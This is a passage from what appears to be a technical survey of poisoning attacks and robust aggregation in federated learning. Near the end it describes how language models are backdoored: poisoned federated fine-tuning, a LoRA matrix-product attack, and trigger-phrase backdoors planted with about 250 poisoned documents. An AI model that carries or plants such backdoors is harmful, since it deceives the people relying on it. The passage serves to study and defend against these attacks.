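A single participant then contributes at most $M/n$ to the average, which removes most of the effect of a backdoor update that an attacker has multiplied by 100. The server doesn't need to know $f$, but it has to pick $M$. With a cap of 6 days, the hospitals' result is 4.6 days under the crude lies and 3.1 under the discreet ones. The cap also cuts the rehabilitation hospital's honest value of 11 days to 6. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, found that fixed thresholds help against some attacks but are ineffective or even harmful against others. They propose a threshold that adapts during training.

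Centred clipping measures length from a reference point $v$, the combined update from the previous round, and limits how far each new update can pull away from it:

$$v'=v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i-v\rVert}\right).$$

If last round's value was 4 days and the limit $\tau$ is 3, the new result is 5 with the crude lies and 3.3 with the discreet ones.

Centred clipping is usually combined with momentum, where each participant sends a running average of its gradients, such as $m_t=(1-\beta)g_t+\beta m_{t-1}$, instead of only the latest one. This helps against the small, consistent shifts described by Baruch and colleagues. In the earlier example, honest values averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1, and attackers could push the median to −1.23. If honest values differ only by random noise that is independent in each round, momentum with $\beta=0.99$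 reduces their standard deviation to about 7% of its original value. The attackers can then hide a shift of only about 0.1, so the median stays positive.

Momentum doesn't help with lasting differences between participants, such as the longer patient stays at the rehabilitation hospital, because they recur in every round. Momentum also requires past gradients, which a phone that the server samples only once doesn't have.

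### Giving the server some data of its own

FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority. The server holds a small, clean dataset, computes its own update $g_0$ from it, and gives each participant a trust score based on the angle $\theta_i$ between that participant's update and its own:

$$S_i=\max(0,\cos\theta_i),\qquad F=\frac{1}{\sum_j S_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n}S_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert x_i\rVert}\,x_i .$$

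The server rescales every update to the length of its own, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a larger one. If the model has two weights and the server's update is (1, 0), a participant who sends (2, 0) gets a score of 1, and one who sends (3, 4) gets 0.6. An attacker who sends (−10, 0) gets 0, but an honest participant also gets 0 if its data call for a change at right angles to the server's, such as (0, 5). The average of the rescaled updates, weighted by score, is (0.85, 0.3).

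FLTrust therefore depends on how well the server's dataset represents all participants. Such a dataset may also be hard to get. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, point out that representative examples may resemble the participants' private records, which raises the privacy problem that federated learning was supposed to avoid.

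### The best that any rule can do

One example can't show which rule is best, since each has cases that suit it. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule $F$ by its worst case. Their robustness coefficient is

$$\kappa^\star(F)=\sup_{x_1,\dots,x_n,\;S}\;\frac{\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2},$$

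where $S$ is any group of $n-f$ participants who might be the honest ones and $\bar x_S$ is their mean. The numerator is the squared error of the result. The denominator is the variance among the honest updates, because it is fair to expect more accuracy when honest participants nearly agree. A lower coefficient is better. The plain average has an infinite one as soon as there is a single attacker.

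No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. For example, if two of ten participants are lying, the server might receive two reports of −1, six of 0 and two of +1. If the liars sent the −1s, the honest reports are six 0s and two +1s, with a mean of +0.25; if they sent the +1s, the honest mean is −0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so any answer it gives will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

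The honest variance is the same in both cases:

$$\frac{6\times0.25^2+2\times0.75^2}{8}=\frac{3}{16}.$$

The squared error is at least 1/16, so the ratio is at least 1/3, which equals $2/(10-4)$. A better statistical method can't get below this bound, because the server can't determine from the reports which pair is lying.

The median and the trimmed mean are both 0 here, which is the best possible result on these ten numbers. MultiKrum can do worse. If the two +1s are changed to 0.99 and MultiKrum averages the eight reports with the lowest scores, it keeps the six 0s and the two 0.99s, because the 0.99s are slightly closer to the other reports than the −1s are. The result is about 0.25. If the two participants who sent 0.99 are the liars, the honest mean is −0.25, so the error is about 0.5 and the ratio is about 4/3, four times the minimum.

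Practitioners have long preferred MultiKrum to Krum, but Bareilles and colleagues were the first to prove that MultiKrum's coefficient is finite. For 100 participants with 10 attackers, the known formulas give the ranges below. The upper limits for the median and the trimmed mean come from earlier work that Chen and colleagues restate.

| Rule | Coefficient is at least | Coefficient is at most |
|---|---|---|
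| Best conceivable rule | 0.125 | |
| Trimmed mean | 0.125 | 0.84 |
| MultiKrum, averaging 90 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Median | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Krum | 1.2 | 6.6 |

The figure of 1.2 comes from a near tie. Suppose 49 honest participants send 1, 41 honest participants send 0, and the 10 attackers also send 0. The zeros outnumber the ones 51 to 49, so Krum and the median both return 0, although the honest mean is 0.54. The trimmed mean returns 0.49 because it averages the values left after trimming instead of picking one.

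The ranges for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, so these bounds don't prove that MultiKrum is safer with 10 attackers, though experiments suggest it is. Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact coefficients of the median and the trimmed mean.

Before applying one of the rules above, the server can also preprocess the updates with nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it. If the original rule has a coefficient of at most $\kappa$, the combination's coefficient is at most $8f(\kappa+1)/(n-f)$. With one attacker in 100, mixing lowers the bound for Krum from about 6 to 0.6. With ten attackers the bound does not improve, though mixing may still help in practice.

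### How many attackers are too many?

The early theory was encouraging. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, assumed that everyone's records come from the same distribution. If each of $n$ participants holds $N$ records and a fraction $\alpha$ of participants are Byzantine, they show that no algorithm can reduce the error in the model's weights below the order of

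$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, with a single lowest point). Gradient descent with a trimmed mean achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors and the effect of the number of weights. The first term is the attackers' contribution and the second is ordinary sampling error. With 100 participants, 10 of them Byzantine, the two terms are equal. Both shrink towards zero as $N$ grows, because honest gradients computed on ever larger samples from one distribution become almost identical, which leaves a false update nowhere to hide.

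Hospitals with different patients won't converge on the same gradient however many records they collect. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe such differences with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of honest participants, $\nabla\mathcal L_i$ the gradient of participant $i$, and $\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}$ the average honest gradient. At every possible model $\theta$,

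$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_i(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\theta)\rVert^2\le G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

$G$ covers the disagreement that remains at the best model, where the average gradient is zero. $B$ covers the disagreement that grows as the model moves away from it. Earlier theory used only $G$, which fails even for fitting a line. Suppose one participant's gradient is $\theta$ and another's is always 0. The average is $\theta/2$ and the variance is $\theta^2/4$, which no constant $G^2$ can bound for every $\theta$. The condition holds with equality when $G=0$ and $B^2=1$.

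Let $\varepsilon$ be the gap that an algorithm can guarantee between the final model's average loss on honest data and the lowest possible loss. Allouah and colleagues proved that, for smooth and strongly convex losses, no algorithm can guarantee any finite gap unless

$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2},$$

and that even then

$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\,\frac{f}{n-2f-B^2f},$$

where $\mu$ is the least curvature of the honest average loss. The fraction $1/(2+B^2)$ is the breakdown point. Below it, some error remains however long training runs, and this error grows with the honest participants' disagreement.

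| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Multiplier of $G^2/8\mu$ with 10 attackers in 100 | Multiplier with 19 attackers in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.143 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 0.2 | 3.8 |

When $B^2=3$, going from 10 attackers to 19 raises the minimum error nineteenfold, and a twentieth removes any guarantee.

The proof is a harder version of the ten reports. There are again three groups:

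- $f$ participants strongly want the model to be at some point $z$, with loss $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-z\rVert^2$.
- $f$ participants want it to be at 0 just as strongly, with loss $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$.
- The other $n-2f$ also want 0, but only weakly, with loss $\frac{1}{2K}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where a large $K$ means that they hardly care.

Either small group may be the attackers. If the group that wants $z$ is lying, the right answer is 0. If the group that strongly wants 0 is lying, the right answer is between 0 and $z$, at a point that depends on $K$. With ten participants, two attackers and $\alpha=1$, it is $0.25z$ when $K=1$ but $0.95z$ when $K=60$. In the ten reports, the six participants in the middle kept the two possible answers close together, but here they are almost indifferent, so the answers can be far apart.

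The value of $B$ limits how indifferent the middle group can be. Suppose the honest participants are the ones who all want 0. As $K$ grows, the middle group's gradients shrink towards zero, and the variance divided by the squared average gradient rises towards $(n-2f)/f$. If $B^2$ is at least that large, $K$ can grow without limit. In the proof, $z$ then moves further away, with $\lVert z\rVert^2$ proportional to $K$, and the error grows with it. The condition $B^2\ge(n-2f)/f$ is equivalent to $f/n\ge1/(2+B^2)$. With two attackers among ten participants, it holds once $B^2$ reaches 3.

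Allouah and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the error at which gradient descent settles when it uses a rule of coefficient $\kappa$. The bound is proportional to $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$ and holds when $\kappa B^2<1$. With the minimum $\kappa=f/(n-2f)$, this expression would become $fG^2/(n-2f-B^2f)$, which matches the lower bound, but the available rules have weaker guarantees. With 10 attackers in 100, the theoretical limit allows any $B^2$ below 8, while the trimmed mean's guaranteed $\kappa$ of 0.84 covers only values below about 1.2.

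In an experiment on handwritten digits, Allouah and colleagues gave each participant images of only one digit and had the attackers flip the signs of their updates. They combined nearest-neighbour mixing separately with the trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates). All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the participants were attackers. That is far below the half that earlier theory allowed, although the data split was extreme.

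The breakdown point is harder to locate in a real federation. Allouah and colleagues had to estimate $G$ and $B$ with a heuristic, even though they had all the data. A server without the data would have to estimate them from gradients that attackers may have forged.

### The price of robustness

A robust rule can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. With only the five honest hospitals from the example, the median would be 4 days, while the true mean is 5. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that the worst-case error without attackers rises with the number of attackers a rule can tolerate. They found a similar effect on how well gradient descent converges. A rule that tolerates $\hat f$ attackers among $n$ participants has a no-attack robustness coefficient of at least $\hat f/(n-\hat f)$. For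 100 participants, this lower bound is 0.11 when $\hat f=10$ and 0.67 when $\hat f=40$.

The accuracy lost to filtering depends on the rule and the data. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier of news articles with no attackers present. Accuracy was 81.5% without filtering, 81.6% with the trimmed mean and 72.7% with Krum, which uses only one participant's update in each round.

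The server also has to guess $f$. If it guesses too low, a rule's guarantee can disappear. Suppose the server assumes one liar among the seven hospitals when there are two. The trimmed mean then drops the 90 but keeps the 60, and its answer rises from 6.7 to 16.6 days. The liars could make the answer as large as they like by sending larger numbers.

If the server guesses too high, it loses accuracy more gradually. Chen and colleagues proved that the best possible coefficient is then of the order of

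$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

If 10 of 100 participants are attackers, this gives 0.125 for a correct guess, 0.29 for a guess of 20 and 0.8 for a guess of 40. A cautious server should therefore slightly overestimate the number of attackers.

Sampling makes it harder to guess how many attackers the server must tolerate. The robust version of FedAvg in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) needs an upper limit on the number of Byzantine participants in each round's sample, and that number varies by chance. If 10% of a large population is Byzantine and the server samples ten devices per round, the average sample contains one attacker, but about 7% of rounds will contain three or more. A server set to tolerate two would be unprotected in about 210 of 3,000 rounds. Larger samples are less likely to contain such a high proportion of attackers.

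Standard robust methods may also filter out honest participants whose data are statistically rare, and minority groups are particularly affected, according to work by Touat and colleagues reported in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024). These participants may have the most to gain from a shared model, but it will continue to perform poorly for them if the server always excludes their updates.

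Sun and colleagues measured this problem in a system designed to help such participants. In $q$-fair federated learning, each participant multiplies its update by $F_i^q$, where $F_i$ is its current loss, so those whom the model serves worst have more influence. A filter that rejects long updates counteracts this weighting. In tests on four datasets, one such existing filter rejected 22 to 36% of honest updates from the fifth of participants with the highest losses. Under the attack that caused the filter to make the most errors, it rejected 92% of these updates on one dataset.

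A server may sometimes do better by averaging every update than by filtering. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that the plain mean has a smaller learning error than leading robust rules when attackers can only change labels and honest participants' data differ enough. This is because false labels alone do limited harm, while a robust rule discards useful differences between honest participants. But the server's operator can rely on this result only if they know that attackers can't forge the update itself.

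### What the newest methods add

Several methods from 2026 try to keep more of the honest outliers, generally by giving the server some information it can rely on. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires that at least two participants are known to be honest, but it needs no estimate of the number of attackers. The attackers may behave well in some rounds and badly in others.

EnCAgg projects updates onto the two directions in which they vary most. It then groups updates that lie close together, using the distances between known honest participants to decide what counts as close. This may leave an honest participant with unusual data outside the main group. To bring it back in, a small generative model creates artificial points along the edge of the honest group, and the server groups everything again. If the artificial points connect an outlier to the group, the server includes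 the outlier's real update in the average but leaves out the artificial points.

The method relies on its designers' observation that false updates usually differ more from honest ones than honest ones differ from each other. Attackers who use Min-Max or small shifts try to keep their updates within the normal variation among honest ones. The server also keeps only two directions, which is very few for a model with millions of weights, so a false update could differ mainly in the directions it discards.

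Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, bend suspicious updates instead of rejecting them. Their basic method compares each update $g$ with a reference direction $r$ and replaces it with

$$v=(1-\lambda)g+\lambda\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}r,\qquad \lambda=c(1-\cos\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $r$, and $c$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $c=0.5$, an update that agrees with the reference stays as it is. One at right angles is blended half and half with the reference direction, and one that points the opposite way is turned around completely. Unlike under FLTrust, an honest participant at right angles to the server therefore keeps some influence.

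The version designed to resist attackers takes $r$ from a small, vetted dataset on the server and also adjusts the lengths of the updates. Xiao and colleagues prove that it converges under weaker limits on the share of attackers than usual. The drawback is again that the server needs good data, and strong bending pulls every update towards whatever those data represent.

Compressing updates saves communication, but simply adding compression to a robust rule can severely weaken its protection, as Gupta, Honsell and colleagues note in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*. They propose an algorithm that combines the two more carefully.

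FUSE, the method from Sun and colleagues, also uses trusted data (20 labelled examples per class in their experiments). The server uses these examples to compute the update that each class would produce on its own. If honest participants differ only in how often each class occurs in their data, every honest update is approximately a weighted sum of these class updates, with no negative weights. The server finds the weights that best fit each update. It first rejects updates whose total weight is far above the median, then uses the rest of its rejection budget to remove those that no weighted sum fits well. An honest participant with a high loss can therefore send a large update and still pass, as long as a weighted sum fits it well and its total weight isn't far above the median.

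Across the four datasets, FUSE rejected at most 9.7% of the high-loss honest updates on average, while removing 86 to 99.8% of the false ones. It still requires an estimate of $f$. When Sun and colleagues set $f$ to four but included no attackers, accuracy barely changed, but the method rejected honest participants instead. In the worst case, the share of honest fairness weight that remained after filtering fell from 84% to 61%.

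FUSE also failed to detect the small shifts of Baruch and colleagues on the news articles, though the attack did little damage there. Sun and colleagues designed a more serious attack against their own method, using false updates that were plausible mixtures of the classes. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, from 82.4% in clean training to 65.6%. They conclude that a better threshold would not solve this, because neither check can identify a false update with a believable mixture and size.

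## How much harm does poisoning do under realistic conditions?

Researchers who test poisoning usually assume that attackers control 20 to 50% of the participants. That means 10 to 25 copies of a program in a simulation with 50 participants, but at least 200 million phones in a federation of a billion, and it is unclear who could control that many. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) questioned this assumption across the field. They concluded that federations of consumer devices are highly robust in practice and that simple defences are enough. Later researchers still dispute that conclusion.

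### How many devices could an attacker control?

An attacker who wants to forge updates has to break into each device. They could buy phones at about $25 each and remove their protections, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or build one by compromising a popular app. They would then have to evade anti-malware software and Android's own integrity checks, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working whenever the training program changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that a team with this much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An attacker who controlled a tenth of the devices would more plausibly be an insider at the app's developer, and could probably take over the server as well.

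They therefore consider two attackers realistic. A data poisoner corrupts the records on its devices once, before training starts, and never sees the model. This requires no break-in, so they assume it can affect up to 0.1% of participants. A model poisoner has broken into its devices, sees the shared model whenever the server selects one of those devices, and forges a new update each time. They assume it can affect 0.01% of participants.

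These limits come from earlier surveys and discussion among specialists, not from counts of compromised devices. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they had inside knowledge of such systems but also a stake in them.

The cost argument for the limits is also most convincing for the very largest systems. The price of an attack depends on the number of devices, but Shejwalkar and colleagues apply the same percentages to federations of a few thousand devices and of ten billion. At $25 each, 0.01% of Gboard's roughly one billion phones would cost $2.5 million before any engineering work. The same 100,000 phones would make up 10% of a federation with a million devices.

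### What a few attackers do to a plain average

Production data are proprietary, so Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated federations with three public datasets. When the server used a plain average, the summary of their results gives these accuracies:

| Dataset | Participants | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
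| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues present these figures as a refutation of earlier papers, which argued that a single attacker could stop a plain average from converging at all. That seems fair for data poisoning but is hard to accept for model poisoning. A drop in accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% raises the error rate by 60%, and it takes only about three of 34,000 participants (0.01%). Ten points is also a serious loss by the standard they use elsewhere in the paper. There they explain that even a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter in production, because a competitor would gain from it and the operator might never find out that 85% was possible.

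The figures are also questionable. The paper's detailed results put the FEMNIST losses at about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning, which reverses their order. And 0.01% of participants would be a tenth of a participant in the CIFAR-10 test and half of one in the Purchase test.

The bigger problem is that a plain average survives in these tests because the server selects so few participants at a time that most rounds contain no attacker. With 50 participants per round and 0.01% of them malicious, the server selects an attacker in about one round in 200, or two or three times in the 500 rounds of the FEMNIST test. A selected attacker can send an update of any size, and Shejwalkar and colleagues write that a single one is enough to prevent any further learning.

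A round of training for Gboard's Japanese model had 6,500 phones. At the same attacker rate of 0.01%, nearly half of such rounds would include an attacker, and the chance of ten rounds without one would be below 0.2%. Shejwalkar and colleagues noticed that larger rounds strengthen model poisoning against a plain average, but they didn't apply this to their conclusion about production systems, even though they say a round in those systems can have up to 5,000 participants.

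Their measure of damage is also lenient, because it compares the best accuracy the model reaches in any round with and without the attack. If a model reached 80% and an attacker then destroyed it, they would still record 80%. The 73.4% on FEMNIST may therefore partly reflect how far training got before the server first selected an attacker. An operator who saved every version of the model could go back to the best one, but would need good test data to identify it.

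### Simple defences do better

The case for simple defences is much stronger. When norm bounding, MultiKrum or a trimmed mean replaced the plain average, none of the attacks reduced accuracy by more than about one point at the realistic rates. In most settings, this held even when 1% of participants were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest forged updates for 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of participants malicious, to check whether slow poisoning added up. MultiKrum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy with norm bounding fell by less than 5 points.

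Norm bounding is attractive because it requires little computation. It measures each update once, while MultiKrum compares every pair of updates, which means about 12.5 million comparisons of very long vectors in a round of 5,000 updates. Limiting how many records each participant may use worked well against data poisoning. The strongest data poisoners had each trained on 20,000 or more mislabelled examples, while an average honest participant had 20 to 50 examples.

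For federations of organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss model poisoning as impractical. An outsider would have to break into a bank or hospital and stay there unnoticed, and a member would risk breaching its contract. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning by the customers of 50 organisations, and found negligible loss of accuracy even with plain averaging of the organisations' updates. But a contract deters members only if somebody can detect the breach, and one member among 50 can control a plain average by forging its updates.

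### What the realistic cases leave out

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks. They acknowledge in an appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in a federation with state-of-the-art defences, even though it does not affect overall accuracy. Results about accuracy therefore don't show whether a federation is safe from backdoors.

They also assume that the operator has already dealt with Sybil attacks. If an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, they argue, the operator should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning. That is good advice, but it leaves out the easiest way to control a large share of the participants. They cite a news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019. An open federation with weak identity checks could face an attacker who controls 20% of participants, which they call unrealistic for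 Gboard.

Overall accuracy can also hide harm to particular groups. In *GuardFed*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined two attacks. Some or all of the malicious participants swapped a sensitive attribute, such as gender, in their records, and some or all added noise to their updates. The attacks were meant to lower accuracy and widen the gap between groups in how often the model gives a favourable prediction. Existing defences did not resist the combination effectively, even when Li and colleagues paired a robust aggregation rule with a fairness method.

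### When attackers have a larger share

FLPoison, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of what happens when attackers control a substantial share of participants. It tests 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and with data that is either similar or heterogeneous across participants, for a total of 2,040 settings.

Crude attacks were surprisingly effective. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 71.2% without an attack. Random noise reduced it to 50.3% and sign flipping to 54.2%, averaged over the defences. The small shifts of Baruch and colleagues reduced it only to 70.1%, but they did much more damage on handwritten digits (MNIST), where accuracy fell from 95.1% to 57.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the formula that sets the size of the shift, which needs tuning by hand for each dataset.

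The defences also had uneven results, and the table shows a selection. The first two columns of figures give average accuracy under eight model poisoning attacks (higher is better). The last two give the average success rate of seven targeted attacks, mostly backdoors (lower is better).

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Targeted success, MNIST | Targeted success, CIFAR-10 |
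|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| MultiKrum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

FLAME groups updates by direction, clips those it keeps and adds noise. Norm bounding, which needs little computation and worked well against rare untargeted attackers, hardly reduced the success of targeted attacks. MultiKrum was the best of these rules against targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but it did worse than plain averaging under model poisoning on MNIST. With heterogeneous data, Zhang and colleagues found almost no robust defence against either kind of attack. Under model poisoning, FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80%, compared with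 about 66% for the next best defences.

FLPoison covers many methods but only a narrow range of conditions. The models are small image classifiers, and the participants are simulated and all take part in every round. Zhang and colleagues tested 5, 10 and 24 attackers out of 50 participants. Those numbers are plausible for a small federation with several corrupt members, but we can't tell from the results what would happen with a billion phones.

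XFED, the attack by Mouri and colleagues in which malicious participants never communicate with each other, has the same limitation. In their main experiments, 20% of participants were malicious. The losses below are percentage-point drops from starting accuracies of 93 to 95% on MNIST and 72 to 75% on Purchase. All 100 participants joined every round on MNIST, while on Purchase the server sampled 100 out of 10,000.

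| Defence | Loss on MNIST | Loss on Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 70.7 |
| Median | 12.2 | 44.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 61.0 |
| MultiKrum | 12.5 | 40.2 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 72.8 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 71.0 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 2.9 |

The model was left close to useless by both FLAME and SignGuard, which groups updates by their proportions of positive and negative entries. FLAME had been among the better defences in FLPoison, so a defence's rank evidently depends a good deal on which attacks the tester picks. Sampling gave little protection here either, because with 20% of participants malicious, nearly every sample of 100 contains many attackers.

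Mouri and colleagues disagree with the conclusion that a plain average can protect real systems. Their experiments don't test that conclusion, since they never go below 1% malicious participants. They also don't test norm bounding on its own as a defence. With XFED, the attacker doesn't have to coordinate the devices during training, but still has to infect them.

XFED adds evidence about attacker shares between the two extremes. Against SignGuard on Purchase, malicious participants making up 5% of the total lowered the model's accuracy by 22 points. A federation with a few thousand members could plausibly face that many attackers. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust where the server can collect trusted data, but the data have to be balanced. When they raised one class's share of the trusted examples on Purchase from 10% to 70%, accuracy without any attack fell from 73.9% to 61.9%.

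### Language models

Federated fine-tuning adjusts an already trained language model on the participants' own text. Participants usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to reduce communication. The original weights stay fixed, and each participant trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is the change to a much larger weight matrix.

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested poisoning on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Honest participants trained on ordinary conversations, and malicious ones on harmful requests and answers. Another language model then scored the safety of the shared model's replies to harmful requests. With only honest participants, the score was 76 out of 100. With 20% malicious participants it fell to 21, and with half it fell to 8. The score for usefulness on ordinary questions rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.3. When honest participants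 trained on a different set of conversations, a malicious share of 20% lowered safety from 54 to 11 and usefulness from 4.2 to 3.8.

An operator who watched only the usefulness score would see little reason for alarm. The attackers also used only data poisoning, which did little harm to the image classifiers that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested, though those tests used far lower rates.

Robust aggregation hardly helped. With 30% malicious participants, the safety score was 15 with the plain average, 11 with the trimmed mean and 21 with MultiKrum. Tao and colleagues' purpose-built detector brought the score back to between 66 and 77. It is a simple classifier of changes in the model's first layer, trained beforehand on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates, so it is best suited to attacks that resemble those examples. The lowest malicious share in these tests was again 20%.

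LoRA also creates a vulnerability of its own in some systems, because participants submit $A$ and $B$ separately and the server never checks the product. Suppose each matrix is a single number. One honest participant sends 0.5 and 2, and another sends 2 and 0.5, so both products are 1. An attacker who sends 2 and 2 has used only values that honest participants also sent, but the product is 4. In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an attack that exploits this and tested it on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2. Standard anomaly detectors missed it, and the attackers needed neither training data nor contact with each other.

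An attacker may not need to control any participants. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that start from a tampered base model, which passes its backdoor on to the participants, in one case through synthetic training data. Limiting the percentage of malicious participants does not protect against these attacks. There is still little research on them, and *FedGraph* (2026) calls the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning underexplored.

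### When the number matters more than the percentage

The strongest challenge to arguments based on percentages comes from ordinary, centralised training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

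With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's. The largest model saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this didn't weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

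They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with a more dangerous backdoor, training it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Whether the backdoor worked depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and adding clean data made little difference.

If this holds in a federation, percentages are the wrong measure of safety against backdoors. Suppose 250 phones each hold one poisoned document. They make up 0.025% of a federation of a million phones and 0.000025% of a federation of a billion. The second share is 4,000 times smaller than the one Shejwalkar and colleagues allow a data poisoner. The attacker would need the same 250 phones in either federation, even though the percentages make the larger one look much safer.

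The finding is compatible with the results on untargeted attacks. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy across the board only if its false updates outweigh honest ones on the same inputs. A rare trigger phrase hardly occurs in honest data, so honest training probably does little to counteract an attack that uses one.

There is some reason to expect the result to carry over to federated learning, because under FedSGD the server's weighted average is the same gradient that centralised training would compute on the pooled records. But other features of a federation could raise the number of poisoned documents needed. Only about a quarter of the available phones contributed to Gboard's Japanese model, so an attacker would need to place documents on about 1,000 phones for 250 to be used in training. Norm bounding could weaken each contribution. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples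 into the same training batches, the attack needed more of them, perhaps because a model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. If so, putting 250 poisoned documents on one phone might have less effect than putting one on each of 250 phones. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened the backdoor.

The federated experiments don't yet show whether poisoning depends on the number of attackers or on their percentage. In FLPoison, going from 5 attackers to 24 raised the success of the leading backdoors by 4 to 37 percentage points, but the federation always had 50 participants, so the number and the percentage rose together. Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the size of the federation but kept the percentage fixed. Neither study held the number of attackers constant while adding honest participants, as Souly and colleagues did with poisoned and clean documents.

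### Attacks on deployed systems

All these federated results come from simulations, and none of the studies documents a poisoning attack on a federation in real use. Mouri and colleagues describe how malware could rewrite the updates that phones send to a system like Gboard, but they call this hypothetical. The real campaigns they cite are Triada and Joker, which infected Android phones, and Stuxnet, which attacked industrial control systems. These show that malware can spread quietly to many devices, but none was an attempt to corrupt a shared model.

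The lack of documented cases is consistent with the argument that poisoning is unprofitable, but also with attacks going unnoticed. An operator who has never trained the model without the attacker doesn't know what accuracy to expect, and a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger.

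## How can a participant collect the model without doing any work?

A free-rider wants a good copy of the shared model without doing the work, whereas a poisoner wants to change the model. In the standard design, the server sends the current model to every participant it selects, whether or not their earlier updates were useful. A company with no data can therefore join, return numbers that look like an update and leave with the finished model. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) introduced the problem and the first faked updates. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2021) then analyzed how such updates affect FedAvg.

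Some free-riders have nothing to contribute. Others have data and computing power but withhold them. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues call these "selfish" free-riders.

### Faking an update

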